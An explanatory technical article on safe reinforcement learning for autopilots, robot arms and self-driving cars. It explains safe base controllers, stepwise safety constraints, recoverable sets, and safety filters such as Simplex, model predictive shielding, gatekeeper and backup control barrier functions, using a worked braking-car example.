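# Safe base controllers and instantaneous safety constraints in autopilots, human-robot interaction and autonomous driving

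## What is a safe base controller, and what is an instantaneous safety constraint?

A safe base controller is a control system that engineers trust to keep a machine out of danger, although it does the machine's real job slowly or badly. Examples include an autopilot mode that levels the wings, a routine that halts a robot arm, and a program that brakes a car to a standstill. An instantaneous safety constraint is a condition that must hold at every moment of operation, such as "no collision now". Control engineers and machine-learning researchers combine the two because a controller learned from data or by trial and error can perform very well, but nothing in the learning guarantees that it will never do something dangerous. If the machine can always switch to the safe base controller before it is too late, it can meet the constraint at every instant, and the learned controller only has to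 improve performance.

### A car approaching an obstacle

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with no room to steer round it. A computer works the pedals and makes ten decisions a second. The *state* is the information that matters for the next decision, here the gap to the obstacle and the car's speed. An *action* is a choice the computer can make, here to brake, coast or accelerate, and each action leads to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A *reward* is a number the designer gives each step to measure how well the task is going, such as one point per metre travelled. In *reinforcement learning*, the computer searches by trial and error for a policy with a high total reward, usually over many separate runs called episodes.

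The reward alone is a poor guide to safety. In their survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) point out that a self-driving car may earn a high reward by driving fast, which raises its chance of hitting someone. The designer could subtract points for a crash, but it is hard to choose how many. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report in *SB-TRPO* that penalty methods often produce unsafe policies when the penalty is small and policies so cautious that they fail at the task when it is large.

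### Limits on every step and limits on the total

Researchers therefore write the safety requirement down separately from the reward. Zhao and colleagues attach a cost $c(s,a,s')$ to every transition, meaning every move from a state $s$ by an action $a$ to the next state $s'$, and require that

$$c(s,a,s') \le w \quad \text{at every step,}$$

where $w$ is a fixed limit. For the car, let the cost be 1 when it touches the obstacle and 0 otherwise, and set $w$ to 0. A single contact at any step then breaks the constraint. Other authors call this a state-wise, stepwise or hard constraint. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, spell out what it means when chance plays a part: an action is unsafe if there is any non-zero probability that it leads to a violation. Suppose that braking at the last moment works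 except when the tyres meet ice, once in ten thousand times. Braking that late was an unsafe action on the other 9,999 occasions too.

The more common formulation limits a total. A *cumulative constraint* requires that the expected sum of the costs over a whole run stay within a budget $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \le d.$$

A decision problem with such a budget is called a constrained Markov decision process. It suits quantities that add up, such as battery use. Wagner and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out.

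A cumulative budget does not suit collisions. Suppose a car is allowed one collision per thousand steps. At ten decisions a second, a thousand steps last 100 seconds, so the car could have 36 collisions in an hour and stay within budget. Because the budget applies to an expected value, it also allows a policy that has no collisions in nine runs out of ten and ten collisions in the other. Tightening the budget to $d = 0.01$ limits the chance of any collision in a run to at most one in a hundred, but it does not protect the passengers in a run where a collision happens.

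Many authors also discount the costs, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts less than one per cent as much as a crash at the start.

The problem is worse if costs can be negative, because a margin at one step can then offset an excess at another. Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show this with a simple two-variable system. They computed the best controller under the requirement that the variables, summed over time, stay at or below zero. The controller met that requirement but broke the corresponding step-by-step limit at time 2. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, make the same point about driving, where avoiding a collision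 does not "repair" an earlier crash. The usual remedy is to count only the excesses. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, for example, add up the amounts by which the cost exceeds the limit and give no credit for steps below it.

The two kinds of constraint coincide when costs are never negative and the budget is exactly zero, because the expected total can then be zero only if violations have probability zero. Wagner and colleagues use this to turn a hard constraint into a form that existing training methods can handle. Most earlier work sets a positive budget, typically 25 units of cost on Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. Wagner and colleagues object that no number of catastrophic failures is "acceptable".

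Authors also differ over what they limit at each step. Zuo and colleagues, like Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, limit the *mean* cost at each step, averaged over the possible random outcomes. A mean within the limit can sometimes include a rare crash, offset by many harmless outcomes. For collisions, the relevant reading is the stricter one, which requires every possible transition to respect the limit.

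### Why a learned policy does not meet the constraint by itself

During training, a learner that works by trial and error and knows nothing yet about brakes cannot tell which actions are dangerous. Shi and colleagues conclude that without some safe behaviour known in advance, a learner cannot avoid unsafe states and actions even in its first episode. Engineers can get around this by training in simulation, where crashes do no damage, but the finished policy may still act unsafely.

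Wagner and colleagues measured the share of episodes without a single violation for eleven training methods, including their own. They used simulated tasks with the budget set to zero and 20 million training steps per run. In one of the harder tasks, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal among hazards, the share ranged from 15% to 88%. The method at 88% earned a negative reward, and its policy was safe mainly because it made no progress toward the goal. Wagner and colleagues' own method reached 68% with a positive reward. On easier tasks, several methods came close to 100%.

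The networks in these experiments were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and a bigger model might well do better. Still, Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to sparse cost signals and noisy finite-sample estimates, which affect all the methods. They advise pairing their method with safeguards at deployment.

It is hard to be sure that a policy is safe, even if it has never failed. A policy that fails in one run out of a hundred has about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so 300 clean runs are only modest evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites commercial aviation's certification threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone cannot establish such a low failure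 rate for a new controller. The alternative is mathematical proof, but according to the tutorial, learned controllers are often too complex for that.

### What a base controller does

Engineers get around the problem with a second, simpler controller, called a backup, fallback, baseline or failsafe controller depending on the author. A separate component, the *safety filter*, checks each action the learned policy proposes and replaces or corrects it when necessary. Each such override is an *intervention*. Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers have to verify the filter and the backup, not the learned policy, so their work does not grow as the policy becomes more complex, and they need not repeat it whenever someone retrains the policy.

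The base controller does not have to be good at the task. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) treats simplicity as an advantage, because a simple stabilising controller is easier to certify than a high-capacity one. But the base controller must be able to bring the system to safety and keep it there. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a backup policy by two properties. It keeps the system within a set of safe states once the system is there, and it brings the system into that set from the surrounding states within a fixed time, without violating the constraint on the way.

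For an aircraft, the safe state is usually steady level flight. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which F-16 fighters have carried since 2014, rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) also gives a return to level flight as its example of a backup manoeuvre, and notes that such manoeuvres often sacrifice the task for safety.

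For a robot arm near people, the base controller stops the arm, but how it should stop depends on the constraint. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass is on a stable surface. Freezing the arm with the glass in its grip respects that constraint, but cutting all power, including to the gripper, may violate it.

In a car, the base controller brakes. Suppose the car in the example can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second it then needs 25 metres to stop. If the gap is 30 metres, the base controller can still take over and stop the car in time. If the gap is 24 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 4 metres per second even under full braking, although the constraint still holds at that moment. The states from which the base controller could take over and keep the system safe form its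 *recoverable set*. A filter has to intervene before the system leaves this set, because afterwards the constraint may still hold for a while, but the base controller can no longer prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the extreme example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

### The claim that such controllers are available

All of this is useful only if a safe base controller exists, and several papers assert that one usually does. Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues make the broadest claim. One of their results requires the best policy to satisfy the constraint with certainty at every step, not just on average. They call this condition easy to meet in safety-critical systems because in many control applications "we have a safe but sub-optimal base controller", and they cite one paper each for autopilots, safe robot-human interaction and autonomous driving. The autopilot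 paper describes an in-flight simulation system built on autopilot hardware. The robot paper, the only one of the three with safe control in its title, describes a damping controller that complies with a safety standard for industrial robots. The driving paper describes a perception method.

The inference is also loose, because the existence of a safe base controller shows that some policy respects the limit with certainty, whereas the condition is about the best policy. This difference doesn't matter when costs cannot be negative and the limit is zero, since any policy with an average cost of zero then has no violations. Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues recommend clipping negative costs to zero and use clipped costs in their experiments.

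Other authors assume not only that a safe policy exists, but also that the learner knows it from the start and can fall back on it during training. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, call this assumption "reasonable in practice", because many engineering applications already have solutions that people have deployed and verified as safe. They add that one could also build a baseline by imitating experts or by training a policy until its cost is low enough. This suggestion is weaker, because such a baseline is itself a learned policy that still has to be proven safe. Stradi and colleagues write that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. For cars, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a conservative rule-based controller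 that puts collision avoidance first and enforces strict speed limits.

Each of these justifications is only a sentence or two long. The papers are about learning algorithms, and none of them sets out to check a real autopilot, robot arm or car. In Huang and colleagues, and in Stradi and colleagues, the safe policy only has to keep the expected total cost of an episode below a limit, so it could still collide now and then, which is less safe than a passenger would want. Li, Shu and colleagues cover both cumulative and stepwise limits, but their stepwise limit is also on an expected cost.

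Whether the "do-nothing" policy is safe depends on the application. Stradi and colleagues list several uses for their method, including software that bids in advertising auctions and must not exhaust its budget. That software cannot overspend if it does nothing, because it places no bids. But the car travelling at 20 metres per second will hit the obstacle if it does nothing.

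## Why does a safe base controller leave at least one safe action at every step?

A crash can already be certain while the constraint still holds, as with the earlier example of the car 24 metres from the obstacle. This makes instantaneous constraints hard to meet. A base controller helps because it lets engineers work out how close the car can get before a crash becomes unavoidable.

### Safe now and already doomed

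The remaining examples assume a dry road on which the car can brake at no more than 6 m/s², rather than the earlier 8. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ stops after $v^2/(2b)$ metres, which is 33.3 metres at 20 m/s. If the gap is 30 metres and there is no room to steer, a car that brakes fully from the start still hits the obstacle about 2.3 seconds later, at 6.3 m/s. The constraint holds at each of the next 22 steps, but the computer can no longer prevent the crash.

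Looking only a short way ahead doesn't guarantee safety. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated a car whose controller planned to brake as gently as it could without colliding within a fixed number of steps. With short plans, the car crashed from some starting points where early, hard braking would have saved it. With plans of ten steps, or one second, it avoided a crash from almost every starting point where a crash was avoidable.

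Correcting one action at a time runs into the same difficulty. In their 2021 survey *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Halev and Liu describe a "safety layer" that replaces a forbidden action with the nearest action that meets the limit. Suppose the limit covers only the next step, a tenth of a second. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the obstacle, every action meets the limit, although the car can no longer stop in time. At the same speed and 1.9 metres away, no action does, because the car travels 1.97 metres in that step even under full braking. Liu and colleagues concluded that none of the automatic methods they reviewed for instantaneous constraints could guarantee zero violations. For learners without a model of their environment, the only way they saw to prevent every forbidden action was to have a person watch and block it. *A Survey of Safe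 Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also rates instantaneous constraints as significantly harder to handle than cumulative ones.

Doomed states can also be mistaken for safe ones in recorded data. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people who collect data from a robot usually stop it just before it hits something. The last recorded state then counts as safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A learner that treats all such data as equally safe can fail once deployed.

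### The recoverable set and the viability kernel

A precise version needs a little notation. Let $f$ be a model of the system, so that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the state $f(s,a)$. Let $C$ be the set of states that satisfy the constraint, and let $\pi_b$ be the base controller. Starting from $s_0 = s$, the recoverable set is

$$R = \{\, s : s_t \in C \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ when } s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi_b(s_t)) \,\}.$$

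The *viability kernel* has the same definition, except that any policy may do the driving:

$$K = \{\, s : \text{some policy } \pi \text{ gives } s_t \in C \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \,\}.$$

The base controller is one of the possible policies, so every recoverable state is also in the kernel, and $R \subseteq K \subseteq C$. From a state in $C$ but outside $K$, every policy eventually violates the constraint. If the state is in $K$ but outside $R$, some policy can keep the system safe, but this base controller can't. Yang and colleagues prove these inclusions under different names. Xue and colleagues call $R$ the "feasible set" of the policy and $K$ the "largest feasible set".

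For the car with no room to steer, the two sets are the same if the base controller brakes as hard as possible. No other policy can stop the car in a shorter distance, so if full braking cannot keep the car safe from a given state, no policy can. Both sets then contain exactly the states where the gap $d$ is at least $v^2/(2b)$. Yang and colleagues use the same formula for their simulated car, which can brake at 10 m/s².

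The definition of $R$ covers infinitely many future steps, which no computer can simulate. Engineers therefore simulate the base controller only for a fixed time, and check that the system satisfies the constraint until it reaches a small set $S_0$ of safe states that it never leaves under this controller, as in Kim and colleagues' definition of a backup policy. Control theorists call such a set *forward invariant*. For the car, $S_0$ consists of the states in which it stands still, short of the obstacle, with the brakes on. According to the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the advantage is that a filter can certify safety by finding one feasible backup trajectory into a small invariant set, without computing a large invariant set for the whole system.

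The simulation has to be long enough for the backup manoeuvre to finish. When the backup is braking, the safety proof in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) requires the look-ahead to exceed the stopping time under maximum braking. The car needs 3.3 seconds, or 34 steps, to stop from 20 m/s. With a look-ahead of only two seconds, it would fail the test at any speed above 12 m/s, however large the gap. This error is inconvenient but safe, because the car passes the test only if it has stopped by the end of the simulation. The short plans in Yang and colleagues' simulation caused crashes because they could end with the car still moving.

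### The proof

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives the proof for systems without randomness. It takes four steps.

1. *The base controller never leaves the recoverable set.* Take any state $s$ in $R$ and let the base controller act once, which leads to $s' = f(s,\pi_b(s))$. If the base controller carries on from $s'$, the system passes through exactly the states it would have passed through from $s$, with the first one removed. All of them satisfy the constraint, so $s'$ is in $R$ too.

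2. *There is always an admissible action.* Call an action admissible in $s$ if it leads to a recoverable state, and write $A(s) = \{\, a : f(s,a) \in R \,\}$. By step 1, $A(s)$ contains $\pi_b(s)$ whenever $s$ is recoverable, so it is never empty.

3. *The filter uses only admissible actions.* Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy. The filter applies the rule

$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \hat\pi(s) & \text{if } f(s,\hat\pi(s)) \in R,\\ \pi_b(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

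4. *Induction does the rest.* Suppose the system starts in a recoverable state. If the state at step $t$ is recoverable, then so is the state at step $t+1$. Either the learned action passed the test, or the base controller acted and step 1 applies. Every state the system visits is therefore recoverable, and every recoverable state satisfies the constraint.

Step 1 is not specific to braking. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) prove in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* that, for any deterministic policy in a system without randomness, the states from which the policy keeps the system safe form a set that the system never leaves while following that policy. Singletary and colleagues rely on a continuous-time version of this result in their work on the F-16.

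The constraint also holds for any learned policy $\hat\pi$, even a badly trained or random one, because the proof assumes nothing about the policy. The safety argument in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) doesn't depend on the learned policy either. It relies on the backup controller and on an analysis of the uncertainty in a learned model of the system.

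Bastani tested this on the cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart has to move while keeping a pole upright. He trained a policy on runs of 200 steps, and at that length it kept the pole within the allowed angle even without a filter. When he ran it for 1,000 steps, the unfiltered policy still moved the cart well, but the share of states in which the pole was within the limit fell to essentially zero. With the filter and a base controller that stabilised the pole, the share stayed at 100%. This was a small test in simulation, but it shows a typical problem with learned policies, which can do well under their training conditions and fail when those conditions change.

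### The car at 40 metres and at 35 metres

The car in the earlier example is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 6 m/s². The learned policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. That would bring the car 2.01 metres closer to the obstacle and raise its speed to 20.2 m/s, and it would then need 34.0 metres to stop.

At a gap of 40 metres, the step leaves 37.99 metres, which is enough, so the filter accepts the proposal. At a gap of 35 metres, the step leaves only 32.99 metres, so the filter rejects it. The car could still brake fully from 35 metres and stop with 1.7 metres to spare, but after one more step of acceleration the base controller could no longer stop it in time.

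| Proposed action for 0.1 s | Distance then needed to stop | Gap left, starting from 40 m | Gap left, starting from 35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 34.00 m | 37.99 m: accept | 32.99 m: refuse |
| Coast | 33.33 m | 38.00 m: accept | 33.00 m: refuse |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 32.67 m | 38.01 m: accept | 33.01 m: accept |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 31.36 m | 38.03 m: accept | 33.03 m: accept |

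Even at 35 metres, any braking of about 1 m/s² or more passes the test for this step, so a learned policy that brakes this gently keeps control. Full braking becomes the sole choice only when the gap exactly equals the stopping distance.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the system starts in a recoverable state. If someone switches the system on when the car is already 30 metres from the obstacle, the induction cannot begin. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) illustrates this with a car approaching the one in front, where some combinations of closing speed and available braking end in a crash under every policy. Bastani assumes more than the proof requires, namely that the system starts in a state the base controller can hold indefinitely, such as a robot standing at rest.

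The induction also depends on a correct model. If the filter assumes the brakes deliver 6 m/s² and they deliver less, as they would on a wet road, it accepts unsafe actions. One remedy is to plan for every disturbance within known bounds. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), which deals with controlling a body's orientation in space, defines the viability kernel as the states from which some controller can keep the system safe against all such disturbances. The same induction works if the base controller can keep the system safe in this way, although the recoverable set shrinks as the bounds widen.

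When disturbances have no useful bound, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) proves such a guarantee for a backup manoeuvre that lasts $T$ steps. With probability at least $1-2(T+1)\delta$, the next state is one from which the manoeuvre succeeds with probability at least $1-(T+1)\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small error rates. These allowances apply to a single decision, so they add up. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. With $T = 34$, $\delta$ would have to be below about four in a billion to keep the hourly total under one per cent. Even that would not meet Shi and colleagues' strict definition, which allows no chance of a violation.

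An error in measuring the state causes the same problem as an error in the model. If the sensor reports 40 metres when the true gap is 35, the filter lets the car accelerate, and it then hits the obstacle at about 3.5 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next step on. Bastani explicitly assumes accurate perception, so that the filter knows where the obstacles are.

Finally, the handover has to happen in time. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another 4 metres at full speed, so it needs 37.3 metres to stop and 35 metres is already too close. Engineers can account for a known delay in the model. The test also takes time, so Bastani treats a test that runs out of time as a refusal, which is safe because the base controller's action needs no test.

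### In what sense the constraint is "easy"

Li, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues called their condition easy to meet because a safe controller is often available. The proof supports this in a limited sense, since a safe action exists in every recoverable state and the engineers know which one it is. Without a base controller, they may not know whether a safe action exists or which one it is, which is why the surveys rate instantaneous constraints as hard.

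We need to know a specific safe controller, not just that one exists, because the filter has to run it. The Gaussian-process paper, for instance, assumes "privileged access" to a linear backup controller and to a set of states that this controller never leaves, and someone has to find and verify both.

The filter doesn't find the best safe policy. For example, if a learned policy always accelerates at 2 m/s² from a starting gap of 40 metres, the filter accepts its action twice and rejects it the third time. The base controller then brakes fully for 1.9 seconds, until the car has slowed to 9 m/s and the test allows it to accelerate again. The car never breaks the constraint, but it drives badly. A good policy would have eased off earlier. To learn this, it has to account for how each action affects which actions are admissible later.

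Engineers who want the filter to intervene as little as possible would ideally replace $R$ with the whole viability kernel, but computing the kernel is much harder than checking whether one controller can stop in time from a given state, which takes only one simulated run. According to So and colleagues, finding the exact largest set of safe starting conditions is computationally infeasible. The classical method divides the state space into a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 grid points per variable, the two-variable braking car needs 10,000 points, and the eight-variable car model that Kim and colleagues use for a highway simulation would need $10^{16}$.

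Learning can approximate such sets. On a braking task with two variables, Hao and colleagues trained a function to mark the boundary of the safe region, and it followed the true boundary over most of the state space. The policy trained with it stayed safe in every state they tested and came within about 1% of the best possible result on average. But the learned region cannot replace $R$ in the proof, because its boundary is wrong in places and the proof fails if the filter accepts even one state from which the base controller cannot recover.

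### What a weak base controller costs

The proof works for any base controller, but a poor one restricts the learned policy to fewer states. Suppose the base controller brakes at only 3 m/s², perhaps for the passengers' comfort. The distance it needs to stop from 20 m/s doubles to 66.7 metres. With 60 metres left, the car's actual brakes could stop it with 27 metres to spare, but the state no longer counts as recoverable. The learned policy therefore may not drive at 20 m/s there, even if doing so would be sensible.

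Yang and colleagues show the effect in a braking simulation where they required the gap to be at least $k v^2$ and varied $k$. At $k = 0.05$, the required gap matches the car's stopping distance under full braking. At $k = 0.5$, the required gap is ten times as long, so at 20 m/s it is 200 metres rather than 20. The car with the stricter requirement slowed down at once, while the other held its speed for a while before braking.

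A base controller that only brakes also excludes states where the car can't stop in time but could steer around the obstacle. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has to move 2 metres sideways into a wide, empty lane to get past. If its tyres can accelerate it sideways at 6 m/s², this takes 0.8 seconds, during which the car travels about 16 metres. A real car would need somewhat more, because its wheels take time to turn. Gaps between roughly 16 and 33 metres are then in the viability kernel but not in the recoverable set, even with full braking. With the 3 m/s² controller, the excluded range extends to 66.7 metres.

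The gap between the two sets can also have an odd shape. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot that moves past a disc-shaped obstacle. A simple controller that passes above the disc stood in for the learned policy, while the backup steered the robot to a line below it. Because the backup heads for the opposite side, its path can run straight into the disc when the robot is passing over the top. Filters that test only an immediate or near-immediate switch to the backup therefore reject the state, even though the robot could safely continue for a while and switch later.

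In the extreme case, the base controller can hold the system in a safe state but cannot bring it back to one. Bastani tried this with the cart-pole by removing the part of the base controller that returns the cart and pole to a stable position. The system stayed 100% safe, but the cart could not move far because the filter blocked every action that would have taken the system out of the small set of states the remaining controller could hold.

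A poor base controller shrinks the set of permitted states, and it also acts badly when it takes over. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) measure this second loss as *recovery regret* in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In each state where the base controller takes over, they compare the best total reward still achievable with the total if the base controller takes one action and the best possible behaviour follows. Recovery regret is the average of this difference, which counts as zero in states where the learned policy keeps control. Their example is a robot that stops in front of an obstacle it could have gone round.

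They reduce the regret by letting a planner choose a better action at such moments, but the planner may only pass through states from which the original base controller could still recover. A car with this planner could swerve round the obstacle if it started while it could still stop. At a gap of 25 metres the planner would not help, because the recoverable states are still those from which braking can stop the car in time.

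To enlarge the set, engineers have to improve the base controller. The method in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) starts from a small safe set and a simple controller. It then computes a larger region from which a new controller can reach the original set without breaking the constraint or exceeding actuator limits. The new controller and larger region replace the old pair, so the filter intervenes less often. The same proof still applies to the new pair.

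## How does a system decide when the learned policy may act?

In the previous section's proof, the learned policy acts only if the base controller could still recover afterwards. Otherwise, the base controller takes over. Engineers were already switching between trusted and untrusted controllers in the mid-1990s. Researchers have since developed rules that intervene less often, rules that correct an action instead of replacing it, and methods that need no handover because they keep the learned policy close to the base controller.

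### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture began as a way to install new control software in factories and defence systems without stopping them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a tested process improvement because the technician who wrote the control programs had left and the last attempt to change them had shut the process down.

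Running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote the new software even if it is better. If they upgrade the majority and the new software has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues therefore judged controllers by their effect on the plant instead of comparing their outputs. Two controllers may act differently as long as both meet the same requirements. They give the example of an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin, which both keep passengers alive at high altitude.

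The Simplex architecture divides the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (in which there is damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. New software runs alongside a safety unit containing a trusted safety controller. All the new software's messages to the rest of the plant pass through this unit, which can cut the software off. The safety unit can also have priority on the processor, so a new program stuck in a loop cannot use up its computing time. At demonstrations, audience members rewrote the software that was balancing an inverted pendulum and inserted whatever bugs they liked, and the control never got worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes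 Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put a neural network in the place of the new software. The network is in control by default, and a monitor switches to a simple safe controller when it detects danger. For an inverted pendulum, the monitor uses a *Lyapunov function* $V(x)$, a number that is zero when the pole stands upright and falls steadily while the safe controller is acting. In its simplest form the rule is

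$$u = \begin{cases} \hat\pi(x) & \text{if } V(x) \le c,\\ \pi_b(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi_b$ the base controller and $c$ a threshold. The engineers choose $c$ so that the safe controller can bring the pole upright from every state with $V(x) \le c$, and they need some margin, because the pole keeps moving between two checks. The monitor then only has to evaluate one formula at each step.

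Equations covering every unsafe situation were difficult to write for the second system, a small rover, so it used a safety envelope, which can limit the rover's speed and its distance from obstacles. Such limits are easy to check, but they protect the system only if they match what the safe controller can do. For the car that brakes at 6 m/s², a minimum distance of 20 metres is enough at 15 m/s, when the car needs 18.75 metres to stop, but not at 20 m/s, when it needs about 33 metres.

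Nesti and colleagues also isolate the two controllers from each other with a hypervisor, a program that splits one computer into separate virtual machines. The network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, and the monitor and safe controller run in the other, so a cyber-attack on the Linux side does not reach the safe controller. The monitor also switches to the safe controller if the network's output arrives too late.

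The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the learned policy, because rapid alternation between two controllers can make a system unstable. The car from the previous section whose learned policy always accelerates shows a mild form of this alternation. After the first long braking, the learned policy gets one step, a tenth of a second, and the base controller then brakes for another 1.5 seconds. A common remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it away. If the car needed 3 metres to spare before the learned policy could return, the base controller would bring it to a stop about 1.3 metres short of the obstacle.

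### Model predictive shielding: one step ahead

Bastani calls the filter in the proof *model predictive shielding*. Kim and colleagues compare it with two other filters and describe it using a candidate trajectory, a simulated run in which the learned policy acts for a time $T_S$ and the base controller then acts for a time $T_B$. The trajectory is valid if the constraint holds throughout and the run ends in $S_0$, the small set of safe states that the system never leaves under the base controller. Model predictive shielding tries only $T_S = \Delta t$, the interval between two decisions, and the learned policy acts only if that trajectory is valid. This takes one simulated run per decision. The base controller must be able to recover from the state that the learned policy reaches in the simulation, but engineers need not show that it could recover from every safe state.

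The short look-ahead causes needless interventions. Suppose a car's base controller pulls over and stops on the hard shoulder of a motorway. The car's lane is clear, but a broken-down lorry is standing on the shoulder ahead. When the car reaches the last position from which it could still pull over and stop behind the lorry, the filter pulls it over, because after one more step the manoeuvre would end in a crash. The car could instead have driven past the lorry and pulled over about three seconds later.

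### Gatekeeper: the latest safe switch

*Gatekeeper* uses the same candidate trajectories and the same validity test, but it searches for the longest time that the learned policy can keep control before a safe switch:

$$T_S^\star(s) = \max\{\,T_S \in \{0, \Delta t, 2\Delta t, \dots, T_H\} : \text{the trajectory is valid}\,\}.$$

The learned policy acts whenever $T_S^\star$ is greater than zero. In pseudocode:

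```
when a new search is due:
    T_stored = 0
    for T = T_H, T_H - Δt, ..., Δt:
        simulate the learned policy for time T,
            then the base controller for time T_B
        if the run is valid:
            T_stored = T
            stop searching
otherwise:
    T_stored = max(T_stored - Δt, 0)

if T_stored > 0: apply the learned policy
else:            apply the base controller
```

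In the motorway example, the search finds that the car can carry on for three seconds and then pull over, so the learned policy keeps control.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the learned policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does. This holds because $\Delta t$ is among the switching times that gatekeeper tries. If the search horizon $T_H$ is no longer than one step, the two methods are the same. With a short horizon or a coarse set of switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding, but a longer or finer search takes more computation.

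The safety argument is the induction from the previous section, applied to plans instead of states. If the system has a valid plan to switch in six seconds, then a tenth of a second later it has a valid plan to switch in 5.9 seconds, because the rest of the plan passes through the same states. But this requires the learned policy to do what the simulation predicted until the switch. While the car is passing the lorry, the base controller cannot take over, because pulling over would cause a crash. If the learned policy chooses its actions partly at random, or if another car behaves differently from the forecast, the plan may fail during those seconds. Model predictive shielding, by contrast, needs a correct prediction of the learned policy for only one step.

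### Backup control barrier functions: the nearest admissible action

The filters above either accept the learned policy's action or replace it entirely. A *backup control barrier function* instead corrects the action as little as possible. It uses a number $h(s)$ that measures how much room the base controller has left, which is positive while the base controller could still recover and zero at the edge of the recoverable set. For the car, $h$ is the gap that would remain if the car braked fully to a stop, which is $d - v^2/(2b)$ for a gap $d$, speed $v$ and braking rate $b$.

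The filter limits how fast this room may shrink. It solves

$$\min_u \; \|u - \hat\pi(s)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(s,u) \ge -\kappa\, h(s),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ under action $u$ and $\kappa$ is a constant that the engineers choose. This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. When there is plenty of room, the constraint is loose. When $h$ reaches zero, the room may not shrink any further.

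For the car, the constraint works out to an upper limit on its acceleration $a$:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right).$$

If $\kappa = 3$ per second and a learned policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the acceleration limit at a gap of 40 metres is 0, so the filter makes the car coast. At 35 metres the car must brake at 4.5 m/s², and at 33.3 metres it must brake fully. Model predictive shielding would let the car accelerate at 40 metres and brake it fully at 35, so the barrier function acts earlier but more gently. The limit depends strongly on $\kappa$. At 40 metres, $\kappa = 4$ allows the proposed acceleration, while $\kappa = 1$ requires braking at 4 m/s².

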